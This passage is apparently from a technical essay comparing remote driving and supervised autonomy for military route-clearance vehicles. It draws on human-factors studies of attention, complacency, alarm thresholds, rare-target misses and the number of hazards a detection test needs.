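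These numbers don't apply directly to route clearance. A gunner with a robot has to keep track of two separate places, whereas a search operator looks for hazards on the same road she is driving on, so her loss may well be smaller. The simulations also provide little evidence about deeply buried mines that show up only as a trace on a radar display. To find one, she has to look away from the driving camera.

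### Letting the robot drive

If steering uses up the operator's attention, letting software steer should improve the search. Researchers at the US government's Idaho National Laboratory tested this on 107 visitors to the laboratory's annual science exposition. They were 3 to 78 years old, with an average age of 14, and none had controlled a robot remotely before.

Each visitor had 60 seconds, and no practice, to find five objects in an arena full of office dividers and pylons: two mannequins, a stuffed dog, a disabled robot and a small simulated explosive device. Half of the visitors used a "safe" mode, in which they drove with a joystick and the robot intervened only to prevent collisions. The others used a "shared" mode, in which the robot drove itself and briefly gave way whenever the visitor moved the joystick. Visitors found an average of 2.87 objects in shared mode and 2.35 in safe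 mode, a statistically significant difference. In *I call shotgun!*, their first paper on the experiment, Bruemmer, Boring and colleagues (2004) concluded that a team does best when the person concentrates on the search and directs the robot only intermittently.

It is hard to say how much of this half-object advantage would carry over to a road. The experiment left out the robot's fully manual mode, so even the visitors in safe mode had help that a purely teleoperated vehicle lacks. A comparison with full teleoperation might have shown a larger gap. On the other hand, some objects were visible only from certain spots, and a robot that got around the dividers quickly would have brought more of them into view. A clearance vehicle follows a road and has much less navigating to do. The 60-second limit also penalised slow drivers, which a deliberate sweep at 100 metres an hour does not.

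An operator can switch modes during a mission. *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2021) reports that operators navigated better if they could switch between driving and autonomous navigation than if they had only teleoperation. In a simulation, letting software initiate the switch as well further improved performance, both in navigation and in a demanding second task that competed for the operator's attention. On a physical robot, however, the operator and the software sometimes came into conflict over control. On a mined road, such a conflict could send the vehicle onto ground that neither the operator nor the software had searched.

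People also keep manual control because they don't trust autonomy. Chiou and colleagues recount that after the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, plant workers drove the robots entirely by remote control, even though the robots had various autonomous functions.

### Judging rough ground from a distance

On a damaged road, the operator also has to decide whether the vehicle can cross the ground ahead. Engineers call this traversability. *Tele-Traversability* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, points out that most work on it concerns what the robot can physically cross and neglects what the operator believes it can cross. The two judgments can differ because the robot's software uses sensor readings from the spot, while the operator relies on a delayed and incomplete picture. She may refuse ground that the software rates as safe, or override a warning because she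 believes from experience that the robot can cross.

According to the survey, experienced operators are better at predicting how the vehicle will behave, while novices tend to drive more cautiously and depend more on explicit feedback. Two soldiers could therefore drive the same vehicle down the same road and, for sensible reasons, cover different ground with its detector.

Meng and colleagues, from the same research group in Beijing, built a system that advises the operator. It combines laser and camera data with the last three seconds of the vehicle's motion to produce several estimates of how difficult each piece of ground is to cross and how fast to take it. A questionnaire places the operator on a scale from aggressive to conservative. For a conservative operator, the system gives more weight to the most pessimistic estimates of difficulty and recommends lower speeds. Fifteen operators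 made 225 drives in the experiments. Their score on the standard NASA-TLX workload questionnaire was 34.7 without the advice and 22.2 with it.

A drop of that size could free a good deal of attention for the search. The experiments measured how people drove, not what they found, so it is unknown whether operators would use the freed attention to search. The fastest drives also reached only 1.2 metres per second.

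Such advice can be dangerous on a mined road. The system learns from earlier drives which ground people prefer to cross, and it rates ground by slope, obstacles and roughness. A hole that someone has recently filled in and levelled, perhaps to hide a mine, may be the smoothest part of the road. The system could then direct the operator over it, and she would have less reason to look closely because the screen has marked it as easy.

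### Full control and divided attention

If a truck hits a mine that a teleoperated vehicle has already passed, the command log will show that the operator drove over it. The experiments give some reason to doubt that she was in a good position to find it, because controlling every movement takes attention that she needs for the search.

Porter and colleagues' condition that a duty should be achievable is useful here. An operator who has half a second to notice a patch of soil can't reliably do so, however conscientious she is. Her duty to search then depends on decisions that other people made: the patrol leader who ordered 20 km/h, the engineers who chose the camera and its mounting, and whoever decided that one soldier would both drive and search. They share the responsibility for preventing a miss, in the role sense, even though none of them touched the controls. (Whether the operator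 also deserves blame depends on more than her workload.)

A second soldier could search while the first one drives, which should help if driving is what lowers detection. But the searcher would have the same narrow, delayed picture and couldn't stop the vehicle herself. If it takes one extra second for her to call out and for the driver to understand, a vehicle moving at 10 km/h travels 8.3 metres before braking begins, instead of 5.6. Giving the searcher her own stop button would remove this extra delay.

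The Idaho researchers' third experiment shows how such a crew might work. They put 120 volunteers, mostly school pupils, into teams of six. In each team, two people drove, two navigated with a map and two operated the camera, and no pair could see the others' displays. The teams took an average of 467 seconds to find three mannequins when the robot did the driving and 641 seconds when the drivers did, so automatic driving kept its advantage even when the work was shared. The researchers did not give the same task to a single operator, so the experiment can't show how much a dedicated searcher adds.

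Crew members also disagreed with each other. Some drivers refused to turn when their teammates told them to, saying it was better to let the robot choose the path. Others ignored advice from the navigators or camera operators. Trained soldiers with a clear chain of command would presumably do this less often. Still, "there's something on the left" is a vague warning for a driver steering around a pothole, so a crew would need to practise what the searcher says and how the driver responds.

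Having one soldier drive and another search would also take two soldiers per vehicle at all times, which defeats much of the purpose if the army wants to use fewer soldiers. *Human-Robot Interface* (Chen, Haas and colleagues, 2006) describes an Army demonstration in which one soldier could realistically handle several ground vehicles in quiet conditions but only one during an attack. A second soldier is easier to justify in route clearance, where the main aim is to get soldiers off the dangerous stretch of road and the patrol may already bring a crewed vehicle from which to control the UGV.

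When one soldier drives and another searches, the patrol leader has to divide the search between them explicitly before the vehicle moves off. The driver still looks at the road and may see a wire that the searcher misses while studying the radar display. If nobody has told them who watches the roadside, each can reasonably assume that the other is doing it. The patrol leader should also set a speed that gives the searcher time to look.

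## Supervising a vehicle that drives and detects

A supervisor doesn't steer, so she should have more attention left for the search than a remote driver has. But software is searching the same ground, and when it reports nothing, she can easily assume there is nothing to find. Much of the research on supervisors is about how they often miss the machine's mistakes even though they have time to catch them.

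### The supervisory cycle

Sheridan divides a supervisor's work into a repeating cycle of planning, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. In *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, an Army review of the research, Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010) add that better planning and instructions should reduce the need for a supervisor to intervene.

On a road, the supervisor draws the route on a map and sets rules for the vehicle, such as its top speed, how far it may stray from the route and what it does if the radio link fails. While the vehicle drives itself, she watches its position and speed, the state of the link and the detector, and the stretch of road marked as searched on the map. If a signal exceeds the alarm threshold, the vehicle halts and sends a take-over request. She studies the radar trace and the camera image, perhaps moves the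 vehicle for a second look, and either reports a hazard or tells the vehicle to carry on. She can also stop the vehicle without a request if she sees something herself.

The status display is a poor guide to whether the search is working. A green light beside "detector" means the detector has power and is sending data. It would stay green even if the vehicle drove over a mine whose signal was too weak to trigger an alarm.

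Learning is probably the weakest part of the cycle. The team checks every alarm, so the supervisor hears about false alarms within minutes, but she hears about a miss only if somebody finds the hazard later or a truck sets it off. After a few weeks, the software will seem to her to be too cautious and to rarely miss a hazard, whatever its real miss rate.

### Answering a request and noticing unprompted

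The supervisor learns from a take-over request when and where to look, and roughly what to look for. The vehicle has stopped, so she can take her time.

Without a request, the supervisor has to be looking at the right picture while the hazard is in it, recognise the hazard, and conclude that the software is wrong. If disturbed soil becomes visible at 20 metres, she has 18 seconds to do this at 4 km/h and less than 3.5 seconds at 21 km/h.

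Pilots, who also supervise automation, often miss things unless prompted. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Muthard and Wickens in which pilots detected only about 30 percent of the changes that should have made them revise their flight plans. In another, by Mumaw and colleagues, an automated aid switched mode unexpectedly 32 times in all, and pilots noticed only one of the changes.

The review also describes a 2009 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues that is closer to this work. Participants watched video from an unmanned aircraft and a UGV, and had to report whenever the icon of a target they had already found moved on the map. They missed most of these changes, particularly when the UGV stopped and its status bar flashed at the same moment. A take-over request also involves a stopped vehicle and a flashing message, so a supervisor dealing with one alarm may be especially likely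 to overlook something else.

None of these people were looking for mines, so the percentages may not carry over. But a supervisor on a road faces a further difficulty, because unflagged hazards are rare. The Kandahar company found or hit a little over a hundred devices, apparently in about ten months. If software had flagged nine out of ten of them, a supervisor would have had roughly one chance a month to notice a device the software had missed.

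### Why supervisors overlook things

Researchers usually give three explanations, which can all apply to the same supervisor on the same afternoon.

The first is loss of awareness from being "out of the loop", or no longer taking part in moment-to-moment control. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses the engineer Mica Endsley's three levels of situation awareness: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. Awareness builds up over time, so a supervisor can't regain it just by looking at the screen. She may see the tyre tracks break off at a patch of loose soil, but if she hasn't followed them for the last kilometre, she may not realise that a break is unusual. Endsley and Kiris found that an intermediate level of automation improved people's perception of the situation but not their understanding of it.

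Declining vigilance is a matter of time and monotony. Watching for something that seldom appears is tiring, and people get worse at it the longer they continue. Wright and colleagues offer some accidental evidence of how dull supervision can be: of the 149 people they recruited for two experiments, five fell asleep during their sessions. (These included about an hour and a half of training, which may have been to blame.)

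Complacency can affect even a supervisor who is alert and well informed. She sees the loose soil but assumes that the software has checked it, and lets the vehicle continue. Wright and colleagues say that inexperience, a heavy workload and a consistently reliable system all encourage complacency. In an experiment by Manzey and colleagues that the 2010 review cites, about half the participants followed a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid. According to the review, the more accurate an aid is, the more readily people follow it when it is wrong.

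Giving the supervisor no other tasks may reduce complacency, which appears in experiments where people do several tasks at once and tends not to appear where they only monitor. But a supervisor who only watches an uneventful road is likely to become less vigilant. Short shifts would help with both problems but would require more soldiers.

The order in which the supervisor sees the scene and the software's answer may also matter. Dzindolet and colleagues found that people who judged a scene before seeing the software's answer tended to stick with their own judgement, even when the software was better. People who saw both together tended to rely on the software too much. A display could therefore show the supervisor the raw picture for a few seconds before adding the software's marks. She would make more mistakes of her own, but she would be checking the ground independently, which is why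 she is there.

### Too many alarms, or too few

Detection software can raise false alarms or miss hazards, and people adapt differently to each kind of mistake. Psychologists distinguish compliance, which is acting on an alarm, from reliance, which is assuming there is no hazard when no alarm sounds.

Frequent false alarms reduce compliance. A supervisor who has stopped for twenty harmless bits of metal will check the next detection less carefully. Frequent misses reduce reliance, so people spend more time checking the raw data and their other tasks suffer. Early experiments suggested that these two effects were largely separate. Dixon and colleagues later found that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, probably because people lost trust in the system as a whole.

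Supervisors also differ in how they respond to imperfect automation. In *Effects of imperfect automation and individual differences on concurrent performance* (Chen and Terrence, 2009), participants worked as both gunner and robot operator in a simulator. Software helped them find the gunnery targets, but it was prone either to false alarms or to misses. Participants who rated themselves high in attentional control, the ability to focus and shift attention at will, did worse with the false alarms because they stopped using the software, while those who rated themselves low did worse with the misses because they relied on it too much. An alarm threshold that suits one supervisor may therefore not suit the soldier who takes over from her.

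The results for misses may not apply to route clearance. People in a simulator can often see that the software has failed to mark a target in plain view, and they grow wary. But a supervisor whose software misses a deeply buried mine sees an ordinary stretch of road, so she has no reason to become more careful unless somebody tells her how often the software missed mines in tests on that kind of soil.

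Some false alarms do little damage. Lees and Lee found that alarms which were legitimate but needed no response increased people's trust and compliance. A metal detector that sounds over a buried tin can has correctly detected metal, but an alarm over bare soil looks like a fault. It might therefore be worth showing the supervisor what the team dug up.

An aid can also be too unreliable to help. Wickens and Dixon combined the results of many experiments and found that when an aid's reliability fell below about 70 percent, people did better with no automation at all. That figure comes from a variety of monitoring tasks, so it is a warning rather than a standard for mine detectors.

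### The Army's convoy experiment

*The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2013) reports an Army Research Laboratory experiment on how much help a supervisor should have. Thirty people from around Orlando, Florida, with an average age of about 25, took charge of a simulated convoy in a town, made up of their own crewed vehicle, a UGV and an unmanned aircraft. They had to keep the right distances between the three, change the route when a threat or obstacle came up, and click on armed people and vehicles in the camera images.

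Each participant completed three missions, each with a different level of help. In the manual condition, participants did everything themselves, by setting waypoints and pausing the vehicles rather than steering them. In the semi-autonomous condition, software kept the distances. In the condition the researchers called fully autonomous, an agent named RoboLeader also proposed new routes, which the participant could accept or change.

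| Measure (average) | Manual | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Targets detected | 54.6% | 65.3% | 63.5% |
| False alarms per mission | 2.43 | 3.23 | 2.40 |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 70.7% | 76.0% | 76.7% |
| Workload score (NASA-TLX) | 69.1 | 55.2 | 47.5 |

The improvement in detection over the manual condition was statistically significant, as was each step down in workload, but the differences in awareness were not. Each mission had only five awareness questions, so a gap of six percentage points is less than a third of a question per person. False alarms were too few and too variable to show a reliable overall effect.

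Moving from semi-autonomous to fully autonomous operation made supervising easier but did not improve the search overall, and it made the search worse for some participants. The researchers split the group in half by their scores on a test of spatial orientation, the ability to work out directions from an imagined position. The lower half detected more targets with each increase in automation. The upper half did best in the semi-autonomous condition, then dropped to about the same level as the lower half under full autonomy. Wright and colleagues suggest that skilled people disengaged because the work no longer held their attention. This is plausible, but the pattern did not appear with the second spatial test, and each half contained only 15 people.

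The research on remote driving suggests that an army should choose supervisors with strong spatial ability, but a high level of automation may help these people least.

The experiment also recorded where people looked. In the manual condition they spent 37 percent of the mission looking at the map, and with RoboLeader's help about half that. They spent much of the time saved watching the forward camera on their own vehicle. They watched the UGV's camera for less than 9 percent of the mission in every condition. In the semi-autonomous missions, that came to about 157 glances of two thirds of a second each, or one every seven or eight seconds. At that rate, a patch of soil that stays in view for 18 seconds would get two or three glances. A route clearance supervisor would have fewer other things to look at, so she should watch the video more, but even with the video available she may not watch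 it much.

RoboLeader took over spacing and navigation, while people did all the target detection. The results therefore support letting software drive so that a person can search, which also worked in the Idaho laboratory's experiment. The RoboLeader results do not directly show how well a person catches mistakes made by detection software.

### When the software explains its advice

The laboratory studied complacency more directly in its 2017 experiments, again with RoboLeader and a simulated convoy. Sixty people took part in each experiment. RoboLeader proposed a detour 18 times over three missions and was wrong six times. Participants could recognise the wrong proposals from messages in which their commander reported whether a danger on the original route was real or had passed.

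One group got only the proposal. A second also got the reason for it, such as fog ahead. A third got the reason and the age of the information. In the first experiment, people who got no reason accepted an average of 3.25 of the six bad proposals, compared with 1.14 for those who got the reason and 2.65 for those who got both the reason and the information's age. Wright and colleagues think the extra detail was ambiguous, because participants couldn't easily tell what a four-hour-old report implied.

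The group that made the best decisions reported the least trust, while the two groups that accepted more bad advice reported more. If a unit asks its supervisors how much they trust a system and treats a high score as a good sign, it could be measuring complacency.

In the second experiment, the map showed the dangers on the proposed detour as well as on the original route, and RoboLeader's explanations were longer. Participants who got no reason accepted only 1.00 bad proposal on average, and the explanations made no significant difference to this. But judging by the scores, those who got no reason also rejected about 3.8 of the 12 good proposals, compared with about 0.65 in the first experiment. Wright (2016) reports in her dissertation on the same experiments, *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, that the fuller map led to more rejections whether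 or not RoboLeader explained its proposals. The map may have made people more sceptical in general, rather than better at telling good advice from bad.

These experiments tested navigation decisions. Participants were prompted for each one, and the simulation paused while they decided. It is discouraging that participants who were given no explanation still accepted more than half of the bad advice when the evidence against it was on their screens.

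An explanation from the detection software could help the supervisor judge an alarm, for instance by showing which part of the radar trace caused it. When the software misses a hazard, there is no alarm to explain. The closest equivalent to an explanation would be a display of the software's scores for all the ground, including patches just below the threshold. That might make her more alert, or it might add the kind of ambiguous detail that made the third group worse.

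### Search robots with and without a supervisor

The best evidence from real machines comes from *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022), which studied 16 missions by a team from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The team had built its robots for a US contest in searching tunnels and caves. The robots detected objects such as ropes, helmets, backpacks and mannequins by themselves, so the study, unlike the convoy experiments, tested people supervising software that searches.

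Four of the missions were earlier hour-long runs in caves, which the researchers analysed afterwards. The other 12 formed the comparison. Two very experienced operators each supervised teams of three or four ground robots over an outdoor course in Brisbane, with 16 objects to find in 30 minutes. The operator could redirect the robots or take control of them in half of these missions, but had to leave them alone in the rest.

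The supervised robots found 90 of 96 objects and the unsupervised ones found 81. (The mission-by-mission lists add up to 79 for the unsupervised robots. The total of 81 seems to include two objects that the operator confirmed after time had run out.) Most of the difference comes from one pair of missions on the second course. One operator's supervised robots found 14 objects there, but without his help they got stuck at a narrow gap and found seven. In the other five pairs combined, the lists show 76 objects found with supervision and 72 without.

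The supervisor mainly helped robots get past obstacles and into unsearched areas. He did this mostly by assigning tasks and setting priorities, and drove by remote control for only about two minutes per mission. A supervisor has less room to help in this way on a road, because the route is already fixed. If a clearance vehicle gets stuck, everybody knows, and the ground ahead doesn't count as searched.

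"Full autonomy" is also a slightly misleading name for the unsupervised missions. The team had set the detectors to be sensitive, which caused many false alarms, so the operator checked every detection in both conditions before it counted. The study therefore compares two ways of directing the robots, but it can't show what would happen if nobody checked the detections.

There are a few signs that people can notice objects the software misses. In the cave missions, the team found 16 of 44 objects, including two that an operator identified from the map after the robots had failed to report them. After one of the unsupervised missions in Brisbane, an operator said that an object the software missed had been visible in one of the images. Both operators had experience of about 100 missions, and helmets and ropes are easier to recognise than disturbed soil, so these conditions made it easier to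 notice missed objects without prompting.

Operators also took longer to look at a new detection when they were directing the robots, averaging 1 minute 43 seconds compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when they weren't. Part of the difference may come from practice, since each operator did the supervised mission first and then repeated the course. If a search vehicle kept driving at 4 km/h after sending a detection, it would travel about 115 metres in 1 minute 43 seconds, which is a good reason to make it halt until its supervisor has looked.

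After watching the robots work alone, the operators trusted them more and said they would intervene less in future. They had some reason to, because on an earlier cave run, operators who took over from the software had rolled robots over and damaged them. Robinson and colleagues treat the growing trust as mostly welcome. It probably is for driving, but it is more worrying for detection, because an operator who watches a robot drive well learns very little about what its detector has missed.

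### One supervisor and several vehicles

Armies hope that one soldier will eventually supervise several vehicles. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues tested one person with a network of vehicles that searched for moving targets, tracked them and attacked the hostile ones. The vehicles divided the tasks among themselves and planned their own paths. The person suggested where to search and had to approve any use of weapons. Human guidance improved the system's performance by up to 50 percent, but gave no significant benefit in tasks that needed fast and precise calculation. As with the Australian robots, the person helped by deciding where to look, but on a road the route plan already determines most of that.

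Estimates of how many vehicles one person can manage vary with how much attention each vehicle needs. The 2010 review cites a study in which people could handle up to 16 missiles in flight before their performance fell, and notes a limit of about 17 aircraft for air traffic controllers. Other studies give lower limits for unmanned aircraft. Unlike a missile on course, which needs no attention, a search vehicle produces new images of the ground for an operator to check for as long as it moves.

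In an experiment by Ruff and colleagues, people's awareness declined as they went from supervising one aircraft to two and then four. Awareness was highest when the software asked for consent before acting, and lowest when it acted unless overruled. A second experiment by the same group found no clear performance advantage in asking for consent. A supervised search vehicle combines both arrangements, since it asks for consent after an alarm but drives over all other ground unless the supervisor objects.

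People also respond several seconds more slowly just after switching between vehicles. At 4 km/h, a vehicle travels 3.3 metres in three seconds, which is more than the 2 metres between the detector and the wheels in the earlier braking example. A supervisor who has just switched may therefore be unable to stop the vehicle before it reaches something she has noticed.

Assuming, as before, one false alarm per kilometre and 10 minutes to confirm each, a vehicle moving at 4 km/h drives for 15 minutes and then waits for 10. If the supervisor does all the confirming herself, each vehicle takes up 40 percent of her time. She can manage two, but a third would leave vehicles queuing on the road.

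If a team on the ground does the confirming and she spends only two minutes on each alarm, each vehicle takes 8 percent of her time, and on paper she could answer the requests of 12 vehicles. But she would have almost no time left to look at anything the software hadn't flagged. With four vehicles, she would have 68 percent of her time free, and on average 2.4 of them would be moving. That leaves about 17 seconds in each minute for each moving vehicle, if she never looks at the map and loses no time switching.

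An army could give one supervisor several vehicles and she could still answer every take-over request, so the records would show no problem. If the commander also relies on her to notice hazards the software misses, she has to supervise far fewer vehicles, or someone else has to watch the video.

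## Estimating how many hazards each method misses

A commander choosing between a remote driver and a supervisor wants to know which misses fewer bombs. No published trial seems to have compared how many each misses on the same mined road. The next best approach is to start from what crewed patrols find, work through how misses arise under each method, and then check whether the numbers in the calculation are believable.

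### What crewed patrols find

In October 2010 Lieutenant General Michael Oates, who directed the US military's agency for defeating IEDs, said that troops in Iraq and Afghanistan had found about half of the devices used against them since 2004. He estimated that the best teams, which patrolled on foot with a local partner and a bomb-sniffing dog, sometimes found as many as 80 percent. These teams also took the greatest risk because they had to work close to the bombs (Pellerin, 2010, *General Sees Progress in Counter-IED Fight*).

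Declassified military records are fairly consistent with Oates. In *Insurgent Learning*, Trebbi, Weese and colleagues (2018) count 43,420 devices that troops neutralised in Afghanistan between 2006 and 2014 and 36,681 that exploded, so troops found 54 percent. Including the 14,578 weapons caches found raises the figure to 61 percent, although finding stored weapons takes different skills from finding a bomb in a road.

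The rate did not improve over those nine years, despite billions of dollars of new equipment. Trebbi and colleagues think the insurgents adapted. When metal detectors arrived in large numbers, the Taliban built bombs with little or no metal. When vehicles began pushing rollers ahead of them to set off pressure plates, bomb makers moved the explosive away from the plate so it exploded under the vehicle behind the roller. The researchers can't rule out that the equipment was poor value. Either way, a detection rate that an army has measured may not hold a year later, because the bombs may have changed.

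The Kandahar company's rate of 78 percent was the highest of any route clearance company, but its own counts suggest about 87 percent. With 14 detonations, a 78 percent rate would mean about 50 finds, but the company counted more than 90, so the two figures may cover different periods. Hernandez Fonte adds that the company had never received a report of a unit being hit on ground it had cleared. That is encouraging, but the company would only have heard of a hit if other units used those roads and reported back.

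All these rates leave out devices that nobody found and that never exploded, perhaps because a battery had died or the insurgents had dug them up. If the Kandahar company drove past 20 such devices, it found 90 of 124, or 73 percent.

An explosion also doesn't necessarily mean that a patrol missed a bomb, because the bomb may have been buried after the patrol passed. The national figures also include attacks on roads that no clearance team had searched. So although "about half" gives a sense of how many bombs the army failed to find despite searching hard, it is not the detection rate of a route clearance patrol.

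### Ten devices on 20 kilometres of road

Suppose a 20-kilometre road has 10 devices on it. Every rate in this example is an assumption and not a measurement.

Under supervisory autonomy, the software flags 90 percent of the devices and raises 5 false alarms per kilometre. The supervisor therefore gets nine true alarms and 100 false ones. She confirms 95 percent of the true alarms, or 8.55 on average, and wrongly dismisses the other 0.45. The software never flagged the tenth device, so she never got the chance to judge it. That makes 1.45 misses, of which 1.0 was never shown to a human. (The example assumes that she notices nothing without an alarm. She might in fact notice something, but the experiments on supervisors give little reason to expect much.)

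Under teleoperation, the operator finds 80 percent of the devices and misses 2.0. All the missed devices are on ground that a human judged, at least in the sense that she had the picture in front of her and drove on.

Five false alarms per kilometre is a reasonable guess with some basis in tests. Rosen's *Detecting Improvised Explosive Devices* compares two ground-penetrating radars at a rate of 0.001 false alarms per square metre. One found nearly all the targets and the other only about 40 percent. The Husky's radar is 3.2 metres wide, according to Army Technology's *Husky Vehicle Mounted Mine Detector*, so it scans 3,200 square metres per kilometre and would raise about three false alarms at that rate. The guess is higher because Rosen also says the Husky's radar raised more false alarms in Afghanistan than in American tests.

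The supervised half of the example follows a short formula:

misses = devices × (1 − share flagged × share confirmed)

If the supervisor confirms 95 percent of true alarms, the supervised vehicle misses fewer devices than the operator only if the software flags more than about 84 percent of the devices. A change of a few percentage points in these rates could therefore change which method misses fewer, and hardly anyone has measured them on a road.

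These figures are also averages over many roads. If each device is equally likely to be missed, independently of the others, the supervised vehicle misses at least one device on 79 percent of such roads and the teleoperated vehicle on 89 percent, so one truck hitting one missed device is almost no evidence about which method is worse.

### Lowering the alarm threshold

An obvious response to a missed device is to make the software more sensitive. *Standardized Down-Looking Ground-Penetrating Radar (DLGPR) Data Collections* (Talbott, Rosen and Koehn, 2018) describes how engineers rank the software's scores from highest to lowest and move the threshold down the list. Each step adds alarms, some from buried targets and some from roots, stones and changes in the soil.

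Suppose a lower threshold raises the share of devices flagged to 97 percent but also raises false alarms to 20 per kilometre. Over 20 kilometres, the supervisor now gets 400 false alarms, trusts the software less, and confirms only 85 percent of the true alarms.

| | Teleoperated | Supervised | Supervised, lower threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False alarms from software | – | 100 | 400 |
| Devices never flagged | – | 1.0 | 0.3 |
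| True alarms dismissed | – | 0.45 | 1.46 |
| Total misses | 2.0 | 1.45 | 1.76 |

The search has got worse even though the software has improved. The lower threshold would have helped only if the supervisor had still confirmed at least 88 percent of the true alarms, which she would have found difficult. At 4 km/h the vehicle takes five hours to cover the road, and it would raise an alarm about every 45 seconds of driving. Spending two minutes on each false alarm would add more than 13 hours.

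Whoever sets the threshold also affects who appears from the records to be at fault for a miss. The supervisor's dismissals account for 31 percent of the misses at the original threshold and 83 percent at the lower one. At the lower threshold, an investigator would usually find that the supervisor had dismissed an alarm over the missed bomb. The supervisor would look careless, even though she was dealing with four times as many false alarms because somebody else had lowered the threshold. Raising the threshold has the opposite effect, because more of the missed bombs are then in ground where the log contains no human decision.

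Lowering the threshold can't help detect a target that never produces even a weak alarm. Talbott and colleagues found many such targets when they buried the same types, at the same depths and in the same layout, in lanes at four sites across Australia. An operator drove a small radar vehicle over the lanes by remote control. With every alarm counted, the radar detected 95 to 100 percent of the targets on good lanes, 60 to 75 percent on average lanes, and 25 to 35 percent on poor lanes. Good and poor lanes could be at the same site. Detection also varied within a single 200-metre lane, possibly because the grass or soil changed along it.

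If the software in the example flagged only 30 percent of the devices, the supervised vehicle would miss 7.15 of the 10, including 7 that the software never flagged. The teleoperated vehicle would probably do worse too, since its operator would see the same faint radar signals, but she could still spot disturbed soil on the camera. Talbott and colleagues suggest that software could use the radar data to predict how well it will detect targets and warn the operator where ground conditions are poor. This would help a supervisor more than a lower threshold, because she would know which stretches needed another kind of search.

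### Why people miss rare targets

Lowering the threshold also reduces the share of the supervisor's alarms that are real, from about 8 percent to 2.4 percent. That matters because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if each one is just as easy to see.

*Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports an experiment meant to resemble luggage and mammogram screening. When the share of searches that contained a target fell from 50 to 1 percent, the miss rate rose from 7 to 30 percent, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later experiments found the same effect with driving hazards and moving scenes, which are closer to a vehicle's video feed.

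There are two likely reasons people miss more targets when targets are rare. They may stop searching too soon, or they may demand more evidence before calling something a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift in the evidence people demanded, but no reliable change in their ability to tell targets from other objects. In effect, the supervisor has her own alarm threshold, which rises when real hazards become rarer, and engineers may raise it by lowering the software's threshold.

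A moving vehicle leaves a supervisor little time to search longer. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* attributes the effect in moving scenes to how much evidence people need before they report a target, not to ending the search too soon. Slowing the vehicle would give a supervisor more time to look, but it might not make her more willing to report what she sees.

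The remote operator has the harder task in this respect. If she judges the 20-kilometre road in 10-metre stretches, only 10 of the 2,000 stretches (0.5 percent) contain a device. Software that flags 109 spots for a closer look makes real hazards much more common among the spots a supervisor has to judge, which is a good argument for automatic flagging. But the supervisor is in a far worse position when she watches for the one device the software missed.

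Very rare targets can be much harder still to find. Players of a baggage-screening game found 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. In the study, *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), detection closely followed the logarithm of an item's frequency. Players seemed to respond to how often each kind of item appeared, so a soldier who is good at finding the usual types of bomb might miss an unusual one.

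The size of the effect on a road is uncertain. Caruso and colleagues found it was larger when people learned after every search whether they had been right, so laboratory studies may overstate it for work where such feedback is rare. A supervisor, who hears about false alarms but seldom about misses, probably falls between full feedback and none. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, which can be a sign of publication bias.

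In *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (Tai, Grange and Honey, 2026), 48 students acted as firefighters and removed explosive cylinders from a virtual burning building. They missed few, whether an average of two or six of the 25 cylinders were explosive. Even two in 25 is 8 percent, so the hazards were not rare by the standards of a road. The more useful finding is that students who had trained with six hazards and then searched for two removed more of the hazards, and more harmless cylinders, even though the researchers had told them the number would fall. A soldier who has just spent a month on a quiet road may likewise need more than a briefing to adjust their expectations for a dangerous one.

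Training and experience don't remove the problem. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that radiologists and transport security officers show the effect too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies that Wolfe and other colleagues later tried. Making people respond more slowly and having two people search together both failed. The only remedy that worked was to insert short bursts in which targets were frequent and people got feedback, but it also increased false alarms. An army could try this by showing supervisors recorded hazards at the start of a shift. A second soldier at the screen may still be worth having to relieve the driver, but might not overcome the effect of rarity.

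### How many hazards a test needs

To show with 95 percent confidence that its system finds at least 90 percent of hazards, an army has to test the system on 29 hazards without a miss. If the true rate were exactly 90 percent, the chance of finding *n* hazards in a row would be 0.9 to the power *n*, which is 5.2 percent for 28 hazards and 4.7 percent for 29. Showing a detection rate of at least 99 percent with the same confidence takes 299 hazards without a miss, because that is where 0.99 to the power *n* first falls below 5 percent.

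| Detection rate to demonstrate | Hazards needed with no misses | Hazards needed with one miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

A system that barely meets the standard will usually fail, because one with a true detection rate of 95 percent has only a 23 percent chance of finding 29 hazards in a row. The testers must also decide beforehand how many hazards to use and how many misses to allow, since a team that keeps adding hazards until the result looks good can pass almost any system.

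The arithmetic assumes that the hazards are separate and typical of the road. Driving over three mines ten times each is not equivalent to testing with 30 mines, because a mine that the radar misses on the first pass will probably be missed on the tenth. Finding metal mines in dry sand is also weak evidence that a method will find plastic ones in wet clay. Each combination of mine type and soil that matters needs its own test with 29 hazards, or 299 for the stricter standard.

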